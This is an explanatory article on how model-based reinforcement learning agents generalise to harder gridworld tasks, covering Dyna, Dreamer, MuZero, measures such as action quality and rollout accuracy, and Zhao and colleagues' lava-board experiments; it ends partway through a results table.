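# Out-of-distribution generalisation of model-based reinforcement learning under shifts in task difficulty

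## What is model-based reinforcement learning, and in what ways can a test task be harder?

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring it reward. In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent also learns to predict what its actions will do and uses the predictions to choose or improve its behaviour. Model-free agents learn what to do directly from experience, without building such a predictor. To measure how well either kind generalises, researchers train an agent on one set of tasks, freeze its parameters, and test it on another set. The difficult case is a test task that follows the same rules as the training tasks but is harder, larger or longer.

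### A gridworld with lava

*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, 2025), a doctoral thesis at McGill University, describes a simple task of this kind. The agent starts at one edge of a grid and must reach a goal cell at the opposite edge. Some of the cells in between hold lava, and stepping into lava ends the attempt. A generator places the lava at random but always leaves at least one safe route. A difficulty parameter, δ, controls the amount of lava, with none at δ = 0 and more at higher values.

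The state is everything about the present situation that affects what happens next, which on this board means the layout of the lava and the positions of the goal and the agent. An action is a move to a neighbouring cell. The reward is 1 on reaching the goal and 0 at every other step. An episode is one attempt, from the start until the agent reaches the goal or the lava. A policy is the rule the agent uses to pick an action in each state.

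Together these make up a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function, and a distribution over starting states. "Markov" means that the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. This holds on the lava board because a step east from a given cell of a given map has the same result however the agent got there.

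The agent tries to maximise its return, the sum of its future rewards. Usually a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks each reward according to how far off it is. The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from there onwards. With γ = 0.9, a state five moves from the goal has a value of 0.9⁴, about 0.66, and one ten moves away has a value of 0.9⁹, about 0.39. If the agent knew the best achievable values exactly, it could step towards the highest. In practice it has a value estimate, a prediction that a neural network has learned from experience.

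### What the agent does with a world model

A world model takes a state and an action and predicts the next state, and usually also the reward and whether the episode ends. Given a map with lava directly east of the agent and the action "east", a good model predicts that the agent is in the lava, the reward is 0 and the episode is over. Running the model repeatedly on its own predictions produces a rollout, an imagined sequence of states. Zhu (2026) points out in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that people also use the term "world model" for video generators and learned simulators, some of which don't take actions into account. To compare actions, an agent needs a model that does take them into account.

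Agents differ in when they use the model. In decision-time planning, the agent uses the model to look ahead just before choosing an action. The usual method is tree search, and the version in Zhao's thesis works as follows.

1. The current state becomes the root of a tree, with one unexplored branch for each possible action. Every branch has a priority: the discounted reward that the model has predicted on the way there, plus the discounted value estimate for taking that action.
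2. The planner takes the branch with the highest priority and runs the world model on it once.
3. If the model predicts that the episode continues, the predicted state joins the tree with a fresh branch for each action. If the model predicts an end, the branch stops there and keeps the reward it has collected.
4. When the budget of model calls runs out, the planner finds the most promising branch in the tree, traces it back to the root, and the agent takes the first action on that path. At the next step it can search again from wherever it really is.

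Zhao works through a case with three actions and a budget of three calls. The first call opens the first action and leaves five branches in the queue, two old and three new. The second call opens the third action, which now has the highest priority. The last call goes one step deeper from there and reaches a predicted end of the episode. The best return in the finished tree, 0.4, lies on a path that starts with the third action, so the agent takes that action.

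The search heuristic decides which branch the planner opens next. In this scheme it affects only the order of expansion, since the planner always chooses the best path in the tree. The order still matters a good deal when the budget is small, because the planner cannot choose a path it never opened. The search also uses a learned world model for everything inside the tree and a learned value estimate for everything beyond it, and either can be wrong while the other is right.

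In background planning, the agent uses the model during training and then acts without looking ahead. The oldest well-known scheme is Dyna, which Richard Sutton introduced in 1991. A Dyna agent acts in the real environment, stores what happened and fits a world model to it. Between real steps, it picks an action in a state it has visited and uses the model to predict one transition. It then updates its value estimate as if that transition had occurred, moving the estimate for the action towards the predicted reward plus γ times the best value estimate in the predicted next state. On the lava board, an agent that once stood beside lava and walked away can later simulate stepping into it and lower its value estimate for that action, provided the model has already learned what lava does.

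This saves real experience, and choosing an action takes little computation. Zhao points out, however, that a Dyna agent cannot adjust its behaviour on the spot when it meets an unfamiliar state, and that it typically generates transitions only from states it has already visited, which ties what it learns to the training distribution.

Dreamer, introduced by Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues in *Dream to Control* (2019), extends the idea from single transitions to whole imagined trajectories. The agent alternates between fitting a world model to past experience, training a policy inside that model, and acting in the real environment to collect more data. The model compresses each camera image into a latent state, a short list of numbers, and predicts from one latent state to the next without generating images. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020), on the second version of Dreamer,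 reports that predicting this way allows 2,500 imagined trajectories to run in parallel on a single graphics processor.

Each imagined trajectory starts from a latent state that the agent reached in real experience. The policy, or actor, chooses the actions, the world model predicts states and rewards for a fixed number of steps, and a value estimate, the critic, accounts for whatever lies beyond. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style treatment, gives the training target for the value at imagined step *t* as

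$$V_t^{\lambda} = \hat{r}_t + \gamma\left((1-\lambda)\,V(z_{t+1}) + \lambda\,V_{t+1}^{\lambda}\right)$$

where $\hat{r}_t$ is the predicted reward, $z_{t+1}$ the next latent state and $V$ the critic. The number λ sets how far to trust the rollout. At λ = 0 the target takes one predicted reward and then relies on the critic. At λ = 1 it adds up all the imagined rewards as far as the horizon before turning to the critic. The critic learns to match these targets and the actor learns to make them larger, while the world model stays fixed. Where an episode can end early, as it does in lava, the model also predicts the chance of that, and later steps count for less. At test time the actor simply acts.

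MuZero, introduced by Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, plans at decision time using a learned model made up of three networks. The first turns the observation into a hidden state. The second takes a hidden state and an action and predicts the reward and the next hidden state. The third predicts a policy and a value from a hidden state. Training runs the model five steps forward and penalises only errors in rewards, values and policies, so the hidden state need not reproduce the observation or match the true state of the environment. MuZero searches over these hidden states, using 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari video games. As *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) explains, the search result is used both to select the action and as a training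 target for the policy.

The choice of training target matters because a latent model can predict perfectly and still be useless. In Zhu's extreme example, the encoder maps every observation to the same constant, so the next latent state is trivial to predict but carries no information about what to do. Dreamer avoids this mainly by learning to reconstruct the images, and MuZero by training the hidden state to predict rewards and values. On the lava board, a MuZero-style model could give two different maps the same hidden state if both have the same best moves and the same return. Nobody could then compare its rollout with the true board cell by cell, as they could with a model that predicts the board itself.

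### Ways in which a test can differ from training

Performance on a single board is weak evidence of generalisation. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes a family of tasks as a contextual Markov decision process. The context specifies a particular level and stays constant throughout an episode. For the lava board, it consists of the size, the lava density and the exact map. Training and test levels come from distributions over contexts, and the two distributions may be the same or different. In Procgen, a suite of procedurally generated arcade games, the context is just a random seed, and the usual protocol trains on 200 levels and tests on the full range.

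Whether levels share "the same rules" depends on what the state includes. If the state is only the agent's position, the transition function changes from level to level, because a step east from a certain cell can be safe on one map and fatal on the next. Kirk and colleagues therefore treat the context as part of the state. In Zhao's version of the task, the agent sees the whole board from above at every step, so the state includes the map. One transition function then covers every level: a step into a lava cell ends the episode, and a step into any other cell moves the agent there. Adding lava or enlarging the board changes which states the function has to handle, but not the function itself.

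Five kinds of change then come apart.

| Change at test | Example on the lava board | Do the rules stay the same? |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen levels from the training distribution | A new map of the same size and lava density | Yes |
| Difficulty shift | δ rises from 0.35 to 0.55 | Yes |
| Size shift | The board grows from 8×8 to 12×12 | Yes |
| Changed appearance | Blue lava replaces orange lava | Movement does; the picture of a given state does not |
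| Changed rules | Some cells become ice, and the agent slides across them | No |

Unseen levels from the training distribution are in-distribution, and the other four kinds of change are out-of-distribution. A size shift is a special case of difficulty shift in which the test level has more cells, more objects or a longer solution than the training levels. It has its own row because a longer solution also requires longer rollouts. Out-of-distribution levels can also be easier than the training levels. For an agent trained at δ = 0.35, boards at δ = 0.25 are out-of-distribution, but most agents would find them easier.

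The survey divides variation more coarsely, into states, observations, dynamics and rewards. Its "state variation" covers the first three rows of the table and is the most common type. Kirk and colleagues found it in 42 of the 55 environments they catalogued, while 19 had varying dynamics. The three rows differ in where the test values lie. If training covers densities from 0.25 to 0.45, new maps at 0.35 require interpolation and maps at 0.55 require extrapolation. In the middle case, an agent might train on small dense boards and large sparse ones, then be tested on a large dense board, where each value is familiar but the combination is new.

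A benchmark can test these differences only if the researcher can set its parameters. If a seed determines everything, the only meaningful choice is how many levels to train on, which is why Kirk and colleagues argue against relying on purely seed-based environments. Even when the researcher can set the parameters, one test often combines several changes. In one set of Zhao's experiments, agents train on boards they cross from left to right and are tested on boards they cross from top to bottom, over a range of δ, so orientation and difficulty change together.

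Changes to a task's rules are a different problem, and researchers use different methods for them. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025), for instance, uses linear approximations of the transition and reward functions around a training context to generate extra training data for nearby contexts. This approach suits quantities such as friction, where a small change has a small effect. It is less suited to lava, because one additional cell can block the only short route.

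### Zero-shot testing and the generalisation gap

In a zero-shot test, the agent gets no training on the test levels and no data from them beforehand. It may still use what it observes during the episode, and it may search, because decision-time planning does not change the learned parameters. The term does not specify how far the test levels are from the training levels. *Explore-Go* (2024), for example, uses it for training and test tasks from the same distribution.

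The common summary of such a test is the generalisation gap, performance on training levels minus performance on test levels. For a policy π, with R standing for its expected return,

$$\text{Gap}(\pi) = R(\pi, \text{training levels}) - R(\pi, \text{test levels}).$$

An agent that reaches the goal on 95% of training boards and 60% of test boards has a gap of 35 percentage points in success rate. The usual suspected cause is overfitting, where the agent has fitted peculiarities of its training levels that do not hold elsewhere. With 50 training boards, it could memorise a route for each. If every episode uses a new board, memorising maps no longer helps, but the agent can still specialise in features the boards share, such as a density at which the direct route is seldom blocked.

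The generalisation gap is easy to misread. Kirk and colleagues note that a random policy is likely to have a gap of zero, and they recommend reporting the gap alongside test performance, not instead of it. They also warn that when the training and test sets come from different distributions, the test set may simply be harder. On the lava board, if extra lava lengthens the shortest safe route from five moves to ten, the best possible discounted return falls from 0.66 to 0.39, so even a perfect policy has a gap of 0.27. Finding overfitting under a difficulty shift therefore requires measuring more than the score, including action quality (the share of actions that are optimal according to an exact solver) and rollout accuracy (how closely the imagined states match the real ones).

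### Why a model ought to help

There is good reason to expect model-based agents to do well under shifts that keep the rules fixed, because the same transition function applies to easy and hard boards. A world model that has captured this function is as accurate on a crowded board as on an open one, so a planner with enough time can use its rollouts to find the safe route. A policy is harder to learn because a lava cell on the far side of the board can change the best move in a given cell. The immediate effect of a move depends only on the cell the agent enters, and this relationship recurs thousands of times in training, on every map. *Procedural generalization by planning with self-supervised world models*, a study of MuZero, counts prediction in novel environments among the key promises of model-based reinforcement learning. It adds that researchers know little about how far this promise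 holds, because earlier benchmarking of generalisation concentrated on model-free agents.

The argument assumes a correct model, but a learned model is fitted to the states the agent met in training. A network that receives the whole board as input can base its predictions on how training boards typically look, and nothing in its training data will penalise this. For Zhu, the success of policy learning from simulated experience therefore depends on the model's accuracy outside the training distribution. Small errors also add up over a rollout and bias the agent's decisions, as *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) notes, and harder boards tend to need longer rollouts. A planner with a limited budget is further weakened by its reliance on value estimates that the agent learned on easier levels.

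The argument is weaker still for Dyna and Dreamer, because neither looks ahead when it acts. Even a perfect world model of the harder board doesn't help them unless the learned policy or value estimate also generalises.

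## How can overfitting be told apart from a task that is merely harder?

An agent may score worse on harder levels because it chooses worse actions there, or because equally good play succeeds less often there. The success rate alone cannot separate these two causes. Suppose an agent on the lava board has a 2% chance of a fatal mistake at every step. It survives a route of *T* steps with probability 0.98<sup>*T*</sup>, which is about 82% for 10 steps and 55% for 30. The generalisation gap is 27 percentage points, even though the agent acts equally well at each step.

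The same arithmetic gives a rough check on any reported success rate. If an agent succeeds on a share *S* of levels with routes of *T* steps, its implied chance of surviving each step is *S*<sup>1/*T*</sup>. A 55% success rate over 30 steps implies a 98% chance of surviving each step, the same as on the short boards. A 30% success rate would imply about 96%, so the risk per step would have doubled and the longer routes alone could not explain the drop. The check assumes equal risk at every step, which is seldom true. A crowded board has more cells next to lava, so an agent that errs only beside lava will run a higher average risk there even if it handles each of those cells as well as before.

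Godin-Dubois, Miras and Kononova (2024) encountered this problem with model-free agents in *AMaze*. Their mazes have signs at the junctions, some of them misleading, and the agent sees only its current cell and the direction it came from. They trained groups of agents in six ways and tested them on 18 mazes, where the groups' median success rates ranged from 26% to 67%. They then presented every input an agent could receive and counted the correct responses. The median share of correct responses was between 72% and 76% in all six groups. One group responded correctly to 74% of inputs and solved 34% of mazes, while another responded correctly to 75% and solved 67%. An early wrong turn leaves an agent with little information about how to get back, so a fairly competent agent can get the same score as a much weaker one. Part of the difference may also arise because the input test counts all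 inputs equally, while real mazes present some of them far more often.

The size of the drop in return on a harder task can also be a misleading measure of overfitting. In *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018) trained agents to throw a ball into a box with a simulated arm, using between 1 and 100 random seeds to set up the training episodes. They tested each agent on unseen seeds, with normal starting states and with starting states scaled up by as much as 100 times. At the largest scaling, the return fell from −49.7 to −58.9 for the agent trained on 100 seeds, and from −101.1 to −110.3 for the agent trained on one seed. Both lost 9.2 points, although the one-seed agent's return was about twice as negative in both conditions. An agent trained on 10 seeds lost 17 points, but its return was still much higher than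 the one-seed agent's.

### Controls for difficulty

An exact solver computes what a perfect agent would achieve on each level. On a small grid, dynamic programming works backwards from the goal. It repeatedly sets each state's value to the discounted value of its best successor until the values stop changing, which gives the optimal value and actions in every state. A* works forwards from the start, expanding positions in order of the distance travelled plus a lower bound on the distance left. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2021) introduced the lava boards in *A Consciousness-Inspired Planning Agent for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They chose environments that dynamic programming can solve and called such properties crucial to the insights they wanted.

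With the best possible return *R*\* in hand, a researcher can split the generalisation gap into two parts. Call the difference between *R*\* and the agent's own return its regret. Then

$$\text{Gap}(\pi) = \left(R^*_{\text{train}} - R^*_{\text{test}}\right) + \left(\text{Regret}_{\text{test}} - \text{Regret}_{\text{train}}\right).$$

In the previous section's example, the hard boards have a longer safe route, which cuts the best discounted return from 0.66 to 0.39. If an agent earns 0.62 on the easy boards and 0.30 on the hard ones, its gap is 0.32. The longer route accounts for 0.27 of this. The remaining 0.05 arises because the agent falls further below the best return, by 0.09 on the hard boards compared with 0.04 on the easy ones.

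Regret resembles an older measure by Murphy (2005), which Zhang and colleagues describe as the average difference in value between the optimal policy and the learned one. They point out that it requires the optimal policy, which nobody can compute in many environments. Even where a solver exists, regret does not correct for task length. A perfect agent crosses both the 10-step and the 30-step board every time, so the whole 27-point gap in success between the boards counts as regret for the agent with a 2% risk per step. Separating the effect of length from the effect of skill requires looking at individual actions.

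A second agent, trained on the hard levels, shows how well the same architecture can perform with the same amount of training. If the solver succeeds on every hard board, the specialist on 80% and the agent under test on 60%, then 20 points of the shortfall are due to the learning method and 20 to the shift. Hard levels can be difficult to learn from, however, so the specialist may fall short of what the architecture can achieve. When Godin-Dubois and colleagues used PPO, a standard policy-learning algorithm, agents trained directly on a hard maze had a median success rate of 33%, while agents that worked up to the same maze through easier ones reached 62%. Using the directly trained agents as the reference would have made the test mazes look much harder than they are.

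The remaining control is to apply shifts one at a time. Most of the lava tests by Zhao and colleagues change orientation and density together, but the transposed boards at the training density, δ = 0.35, change only the orientation. Comparing the results at δ = 0.45 and 0.55 with the score on those boards, instead of with the training score, isolates the effect of density. Transposing a board does not change the length of its shortest route, so if an agent does worse on the transposed copy, the difficulty of the board cannot be the reason.

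### Measuring the quality of actions

Action quality is the share of the agent's actions that are optimal according to an exact solver. For one attempt of *T* steps,

$$\text{Action quality} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \mathbb{1}\left[a_t \in A^*(s_t)\right]$$

where $A^*(s_t)$ is the set of optimal actions in the state the agent has reached, and the bracket counts 1 if the chosen action belongs to that set and 0 otherwise. The solver judges each action from the agent's actual position. An agent that takes a wrong turn and then heads back by the shortest way loses marks only for the wrong turn.

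Average action quality depends on whether each attempt or each move counts equally. Suppose one attempt consists of 10 optimal moves and another ends in lava on the first move. Action quality is 50% if each attempt counts equally, but 91% (10 out of 11) if each move does. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, average within each attempt first, so a short, disastrous attempt counts as much as a long, good one.

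Several actions may be equally good. For example, if the goal is three columns to the right and three rows down on an open grid, moving right and moving down are both optimal. Comparing the agent with a single path from the solver will count some optimal moves as errors. Arghal and colleagues avoid this by counting any optimal action as correct. Ties also raise the score of an agent that acts at random, which gets 50% where two of four moves are optimal and 25% where only one is. Obstacles tend to remove ties, so action quality can fall on dense boards even when the agent is equally skilled. One correction is to subtract the chance level *c* and rescale, giving (action quality − *c*)/(1 − *c*). A score of 90% with two optimal moves and a score of 85% with one both become 0.8.

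Action quality also depends on which states the agent visits. An agent that dies on its third move never faces the narrow gap in the middle of the board, while one that shuttles between two cells may have the same mistake counted many times. Two agents on the same map can therefore be scored on different decisions. Scoring them on a common set of states, such as every safe cell or every cell on the solver's routes, makes the comparison fairer. Godin-Dubois and colleagues took this approach furthest by using an inventory of all inputs, but they acknowledge that it may test an agent on configurations it never saw in training.

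Finally, action quality counts every suboptimal action as one error, whether it delays the agent or kills it. With γ = 0.9, a state five moves from the goal is worth 0.66. Bumping into the edge of the board and staying put reduces this to 0.59, and stepping away from the goal reduces it to 0.53. Stepping into lava reduces it to 0, a loss ten times as large as that from the bump. An agent with 95% action quality may therefore always reach the goal if its errors only delay it, or usually die first if they are fatal. Studies of tasks with fatal actions need to report either the rate of fatal actions or the average value lost per action as well.

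### A language-model agent measured against A*

Arghal and colleagues provide a recent example of a solver-referenced design, in which A* supplies the optimal actions. Their agent is GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight language model from OpenAI. It receives the whole grid as text, with one token per cell, and chooses one move at a time. The grids come in five sizes, from 7×7 to 15×15, and six obstacle densities, from fully open to a maze without loops. The researchers generated 10 grids for each combination, 300 in all, and ran 10 attempts on each grid. Each attempt could last at most 1.5 times as many steps as the shortest route. The obstacles are walls, and walking into one only wastes a step, so no action is fatal.

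| Grid size | Optimal actions | Obstacle density | Optimal actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7×7 | 97.3% | 0.0 | 100.0% |
| 9×9 | 95.2% | 0.2 | 94.5% |
| 11×11 | 84.1% | 0.4 | 88.9% |
| 13×13 | 79.4% | 0.6 | 87.3% |
| 15×15 | 78.7% | 0.8 | 84.4% |
| | | 1.0 | 66.6% |

Action quality falls as grid size and density increase, so the agent chooses worse actions on harder grids. Having fewer equally good moves explains only part of the decline. At density 1.0 there are no loops, so each position has exactly one optimal move and the chance level is 25%, yet the corrected score is about 0.55, compared with 1 on open grids. Distance from the goal also matters, but with size and density held constant, its effect was significant only on the larger grids.

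The step limit could make the success rate exaggerate such a decline. If every wrong move takes the agent one step further from the goal, an agent with action quality *a* advances by 2*a* − 1 steps per move on average. To reach the goal within 1.5 times the shortest route, it must advance by at least two thirds of a step per move, which requires *a* to be at least about 83%. Average action quality is 84.1% on 11×11 grids, just above this threshold, and 79.4% on 13×13 grids, below it. This drop of about five points could therefore turn many successes into failures.

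The researchers also tested changes that do not alter the difficulty. They reflected, rotated and transposed the grids and swapped the start with the goal, and found no statistically significant difference on any measure across 300 pairs of grids. Adding an irrelevant object did affect the agent. In grids with a key but no door to unlock, it picked up the useless key in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. Difficulty cannot explain this, because the same task with a locked door is harder and the agent solved it every time. Another test placed a useless key on one of two equally short paths. The share of optimal actions was slightly higher with the key than without it (76.0% and 74.3%), but the success rate was lower (71.4% and 75.5%). These differences are small compared with the variation between attempts, but they show that the two measures can move in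 opposite directions.

To find out why the agent erred, Arghal and colleagues trained a small network, called a probe, to reconstruct the grid from the language model's internal activations. They then computed the best move on the reconstructed grid. On average, 58% of the agent's wrong moves would have been right on that grid. The share was 88% at density 0.2 and 37% at density 1.0, so an inaccurate internal map accounts for a smaller share of the errors on the most maze-like grids. This attribution is tentative because the probe identified only about 70% of cells correctly and may have introduced some of the map's mistakes, and because altering the activations at a single layer did not change the agent's behaviour.

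This agent works from a prompt and was not trained on these grids, so there is no training score to compare with the test scores. The experiment shows that action quality declines with difficulty, but it cannot establish overfitting.

### Measuring the accuracy of rollouts

The accuracy of a world model can be measured at one step or over several. For one-step error, the researcher gives the model a true state and an action and compares the prediction with the true next state. The error may be the share of cells predicted wrongly or, when the state is a list of numbers, the average difference between the numbers. Learned latent states can have very different scales, so Zhao and colleagues divide by the size of the true state. Their relative L1 error is

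$$\text{Relative L1} = \frac{\text{mean}\,|\hat{s}_{t+1} - s_{t+1}|}{\text{mean}\,|s_{t+1}|}$$

where $\hat{s}_{t+1}$ is the predicted next state and $s_{t+1}$ the true one, with both means taken over all the numbers in the state. If the true state is (2, −1, 0.5, 0.5) and the prediction is (1.8, −1, 0.5, 0.9), the mean absolute error is 0.15, the mean absolute size is 1, and the relative error is 15%.

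A latent model's prediction is compared with a next state produced by the agent's own encoder, the network that turns an observation into a latent state. If the encoder fails to represent a lava cell on an unfamiliar board, the prediction and the target may both omit it, so the error is low even though the agent walks into the lava. Checking the predicted rewards and episode ends against those from the real environment can reveal this problem, because the real values don't depend on the encoder.

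One-step error covers only predictions from true states, whereas a planner also applies the model to its own predictions. Cumulative error follows the rollout. The researcher takes the actions in the path the planner chose, runs them in both the world model and the true environment, and adds up the differences:

$$E_K = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \lVert \hat{s}_{t+k} - s_{t+k} \rVert_1.$$

Zhao and colleagues measured this during tree search, using a perfect simulator to supply the true states. Error should be measured on the chosen path because that path determines the action. However, the chosen path is a biased sample, since a planner selects paths with high predicted value and so tends to pick those the model overestimates. Error may therefore be lower on random paths than on chosen ones. Error summed over ten steps will usually exceed error summed over five, so comparisons between easy and hard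 boards need a fixed depth or an average per step. A later section covers how the error grows with depth.

All of these measures are averages, so they can hide a single mistake that kills the agent. On an 8×8 board, a model that predicts 63 of the 64 cells correctly is 98.4% accurate, but the agent dies if the missed cell is lava on its planned route. On a 12×12 board, the same single mistake leaves the model 99.3% accurate, so accuracy rises with board size even though the mistake is just as deadly. Even a useless model that predicts that nothing ever changes gets 62 of 64 cells right, or 96.9%, when the agent moves to a neighbouring cell, because the move alters only the cell the agent leaves and the one it enters.

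Zhao and colleagues measure error separately for relevant and irrelevant cells. Relevant cells are those that changed during the step or affected the reward or the end of the episode. In training, the error on irrelevant cells fell very quickly, so an average over all cells would have made the model look better than it was at predicting the relevant ones. Predictions of the end of an episode need similar treatment because, if one step in 50 is fatal, a model that never predicts death is right 98% of the time. The type of error also matters. Predicting lava where there is none may send the agent on a detour or make a passable route look blocked, but missing real lava can end the episode.

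### Why accurate replay is not enough

In a replay test, the researcher feeds recorded actions into the world model and compares the predicted states with the recorded ones. The actions are fixed in advance, so prediction errors cannot affect them. When an agent instead chooses its actions from the predicted states, a small error can change the next action and lead to a state outside the recording. A world model that is accurate under replay may therefore be inaccurate when an agent acts on its predictions.

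The distinction matters in robotics, where researchers hope to test policies inside world models instead of on physical robots. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied seven video-generating world models for this purpose. In its closed-loop tests, the policy chooses an action based on a generated image, and the model generates the images that follow, until the task ends. The researchers then check whether the simulated attempt has the same outcome as the real one. Several models submitted to a public challenge overestimated success. Their videos looked plausible but could show poor actions succeeding, such as a banana landing in the basket after a grasp that would have missed it.

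Some common measures of video quality correlated negatively with human ratings of how faithfully each rollout reproduced the real attempt and its outcome. The correlations were −0.45 for background stability and −0.42 for stability in pixel texture. Ma and colleagues explain that a completely static video scores well on stability even though it shows no effect of any action. The gridworld model that predicts no change has the same fault. Image quality early in a rollout was also a poor guide to quality later on. Of five models without added memory, Stable Video Diffusion produced the most realistic images over the first 8 seconds, as measured by Fréchet inception distance, a statistical comparison between generated and real images. Its images were the least realistic of the five over the last 8 seconds of a 40-second rollout.

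GigaWorld-1, which Ma and colleagues built in response, matched the real success rates on four manipulation tasks more closely than the challenge models did. The developers ran this evaluation themselves and relied partly on a vision-language model to judge the outcomes. It gave exactly the same score as the human raters on 88% of videos. The headline improvement of 14.9% is in an average of six automatic video measures, not in agreement with real outcomes. The study nonetheless gives good reason to test a world model with the policy that will use it, and to include policies that fail.

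### Reading the two measures together

If only one of action quality and rollout accuracy falls, the likely cause depends on which one. In the following table, "good" and "accurate" are relative to the same agent's results on its training distribution, corrected for ties and rollout depth.

| | Rollouts accurate | Rollouts inaccurate |
|---|---|---|
| Actions good | The agent generalises. Lower success probably reflects longer or less forgiving levels. | The errors may not affect decisions, or the value estimate may be good enough to guide the agent without the model. Switch planning off to check. |
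| Actions bad | The value estimate, the search heuristic or the planning budget is the likely cause. Change the heuristic or the budget to check. | The world model is a likely cause, but the value estimate may be failing too. Use the true model to check. |

Two measurements on the same boards show only that failures occur together, so the table suggests possible causes without establishing them. A substitution test checks a possible cause by replacing one component of the agent, keeping the rest unchanged and measuring action quality again.

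Replacing the learned world model with the true one tests whether prediction errors cause the bad actions. The planner should keep its usual search budget and value estimate, because an exhaustive search with a perfect model would solve any board regardless of what the agent had learned. If action quality recovers, prediction errors were the cause; otherwise, improving the model alone will not help.

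For a background planner, the true model has to replace the learned one during training. Zhao and colleagues did this with Dyna, which updates a value estimate from single imagined transitions. With a learned model, Dyna performed badly even on the training distribution, probably because early, inaccurate predictions permanently damaged the value estimate. With true transitions, it learned the training boards well but showed no significant advantage over model-free agents on the out-of-distribution boards. Model errors therefore cannot explain its failure to generalise. Zhao and colleagues suspect that Dyna fails because it concentrates on states the agent has already observed.

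With planning switched off, the agent takes the action with the highest value estimate. If its actions are just as good as before, the search contributed nothing and the accuracy of the rollouts hardly mattered. If they improve, planning was making them worse. Zhao and colleagues included agents that planned during training but not at test time. Comparing these with model-free agents built from the same networks helps separate two benefits that a single score would combine, better value estimates from planning during training and better choices from planning at test time.

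Changing the search heuristic tests the order in which the planner explores. Zhao and colleagues compared best-first search, which opens the branch with the highest estimated return, with a search that opens branches at random. On transposed boards at δ = 0.35, the random search did significantly better. Random order uses no knowledge, so the value estimates must have been directing the planner's search to the wrong branches when it had only five model calls. The researchers concluded that their value estimators did not generalise well. The test does not measure all the harm from poor estimates, because even with random search the planner uses them to compare the paths it has found. Replacing them with the solver's exact values in that comparison would show how much harm they do there.

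Replacing one component at a time can miss a fault when two components fail together. For example, an agent's action quality might rise from 60% to 62% with the true model, to 63% with exact values, and to 98% with both. Each component would seem hardly to matter if replaced alone, because the fault in the other would still limit the agent. Testing combinations is therefore worthwhile when there is enough compute.

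### Overfitting as a change during training

Testing only the finished agent doesn't show how its failures developed, so researchers save copies of the agent at intervals during training and test each copy on the same set of levels. If test results improve but stay below training results, the test levels may simply be harder. If test results start to get worse while training results keep improving, that is a direct sign of overfitting, because the agent has started to learn things that help only in training.

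Zhang and colleagues observed this pattern in a version of their throwing task with five boxes, only one of which gives a reward. When trained on a single seed, the policy first learned simple behaviour that worked slightly better on unseen seeds. With more training, it fitted that seed more closely and its test performance dropped. Adding a world model did not prevent overfitting in their experiments. When they also trained the networks to predict the next state and reward, the gap between training and test performance grew on the original throwing task and appeared on a reaching task that had shown none. The agents did not plan with these predictions, so the result shows only the effect of learning a model.

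For the lava boards, it helps to plot separate curves for the training maps, new maps at the training density and denser maps. A fall on the new maps indicates that the agent is memorising individual maps. If only the curve for denser maps falls, the agent is specialising in the training density. Plotting action quality and rollout error separately also shows which deteriorates. Zhao and colleagues plotted both for the agents in the next section.

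Repeated runs are needed to confirm a decline in test performance during training, because reinforcement learning is unstable and a single run can get worse by chance. The absence of a decline doesn't rule out overfitting, since an agent may rely on a feature of its training levels from the beginning, which keeps its test performance low throughout. Zhang and colleagues tested directly for memorisation by giving parts of the state space arbitrary rewards that differed between training seeds. In a pole-balancing task, an agent trained on one seed learned the arbitrary rewards, while an agent trained on 100 seeds could not memorise them all and learned the genuine reward instead. The second agent's performance collapsed when the researchers made every reward arbitrary.

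## What happened when planning agents were tested on progressively harder gridworlds?

Zhao and colleagues trained several kinds of agent on gridworlds with a single lava density, then tested them on gridworlds rotated by 90 degrees at four densities. They also tracked action quality and rollout error throughout training, which gives some evidence about why agents failed. Chapter 4 of Zhao's 2025 thesis presents the study again, with confidence intervals and a revised description of some agents.

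### The boards and the agents

Each board has 8×8 cells. In training, the agent starts at a random position on the left or right edge, and the goal lies on the opposite edge. Each eligible cell in between holds lava with probability 0.35. The agent can turn left, turn right or step forward, and it learns from 2.5 million steps in the environment. Every episode uses a new board because an agent could memorise a fixed one, as Zhao and colleagues explain on the blog of Mila, a research institute in Montréal.

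For the test, the researchers froze the agent's parameters and turned the boards so that the agent had to cross between the top and bottom edges. The turned boards had lava densities of 0.25, 0.35, 0.45 and 0.55. Only those at 0.35, the training density, isolate the effect of the turn, and those at 0.25 should be easier than the training boards. The researchers did not test denser boards in the original orientation, so the study shows the effect of extra lava only on turned boards.

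The planning agents run a new search before every action, using at most five calls to the world model. Crossing eight columns takes at least seven forward steps, so a search from the starting edge cannot reach the goal. The planner must therefore score its imagined paths using the value estimates at their ends. It uses best-first search on the training distribution and random search on the turned boards.

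All the agents build on the same model-free learner, a version of Double DQN, which estimates the value of each action and normally takes the one with the highest estimate. All but one represent the board as a set of 64 objects, one per cell. The bottleneck planner selects a few of these objects for each prediction, eight in its main version. Each kind of agent had 20 independent training runs.

| Agent | How it uses a world model | On the training distribution | On the turned boards |
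|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck planner | Looks ahead, using a few selected objects per prediction | Learns the task | Best of the agents compared, at all four densities |
| Planner without a bottleneck | Looks ahead, using all 64 objects | Learns the task | Clearly worse than the bottleneck planner |
| Model-free agent | Has none | Learns the task | Worse than the planners, even with their search switched off |
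| Dyna with a learned model | Trains on imagined transitions | Performs badly | Tells little, because it had not learned the task |
| Dyna with the true model | Trains on correct extra transitions | Learns the task | No significant gain over the model-free agent |
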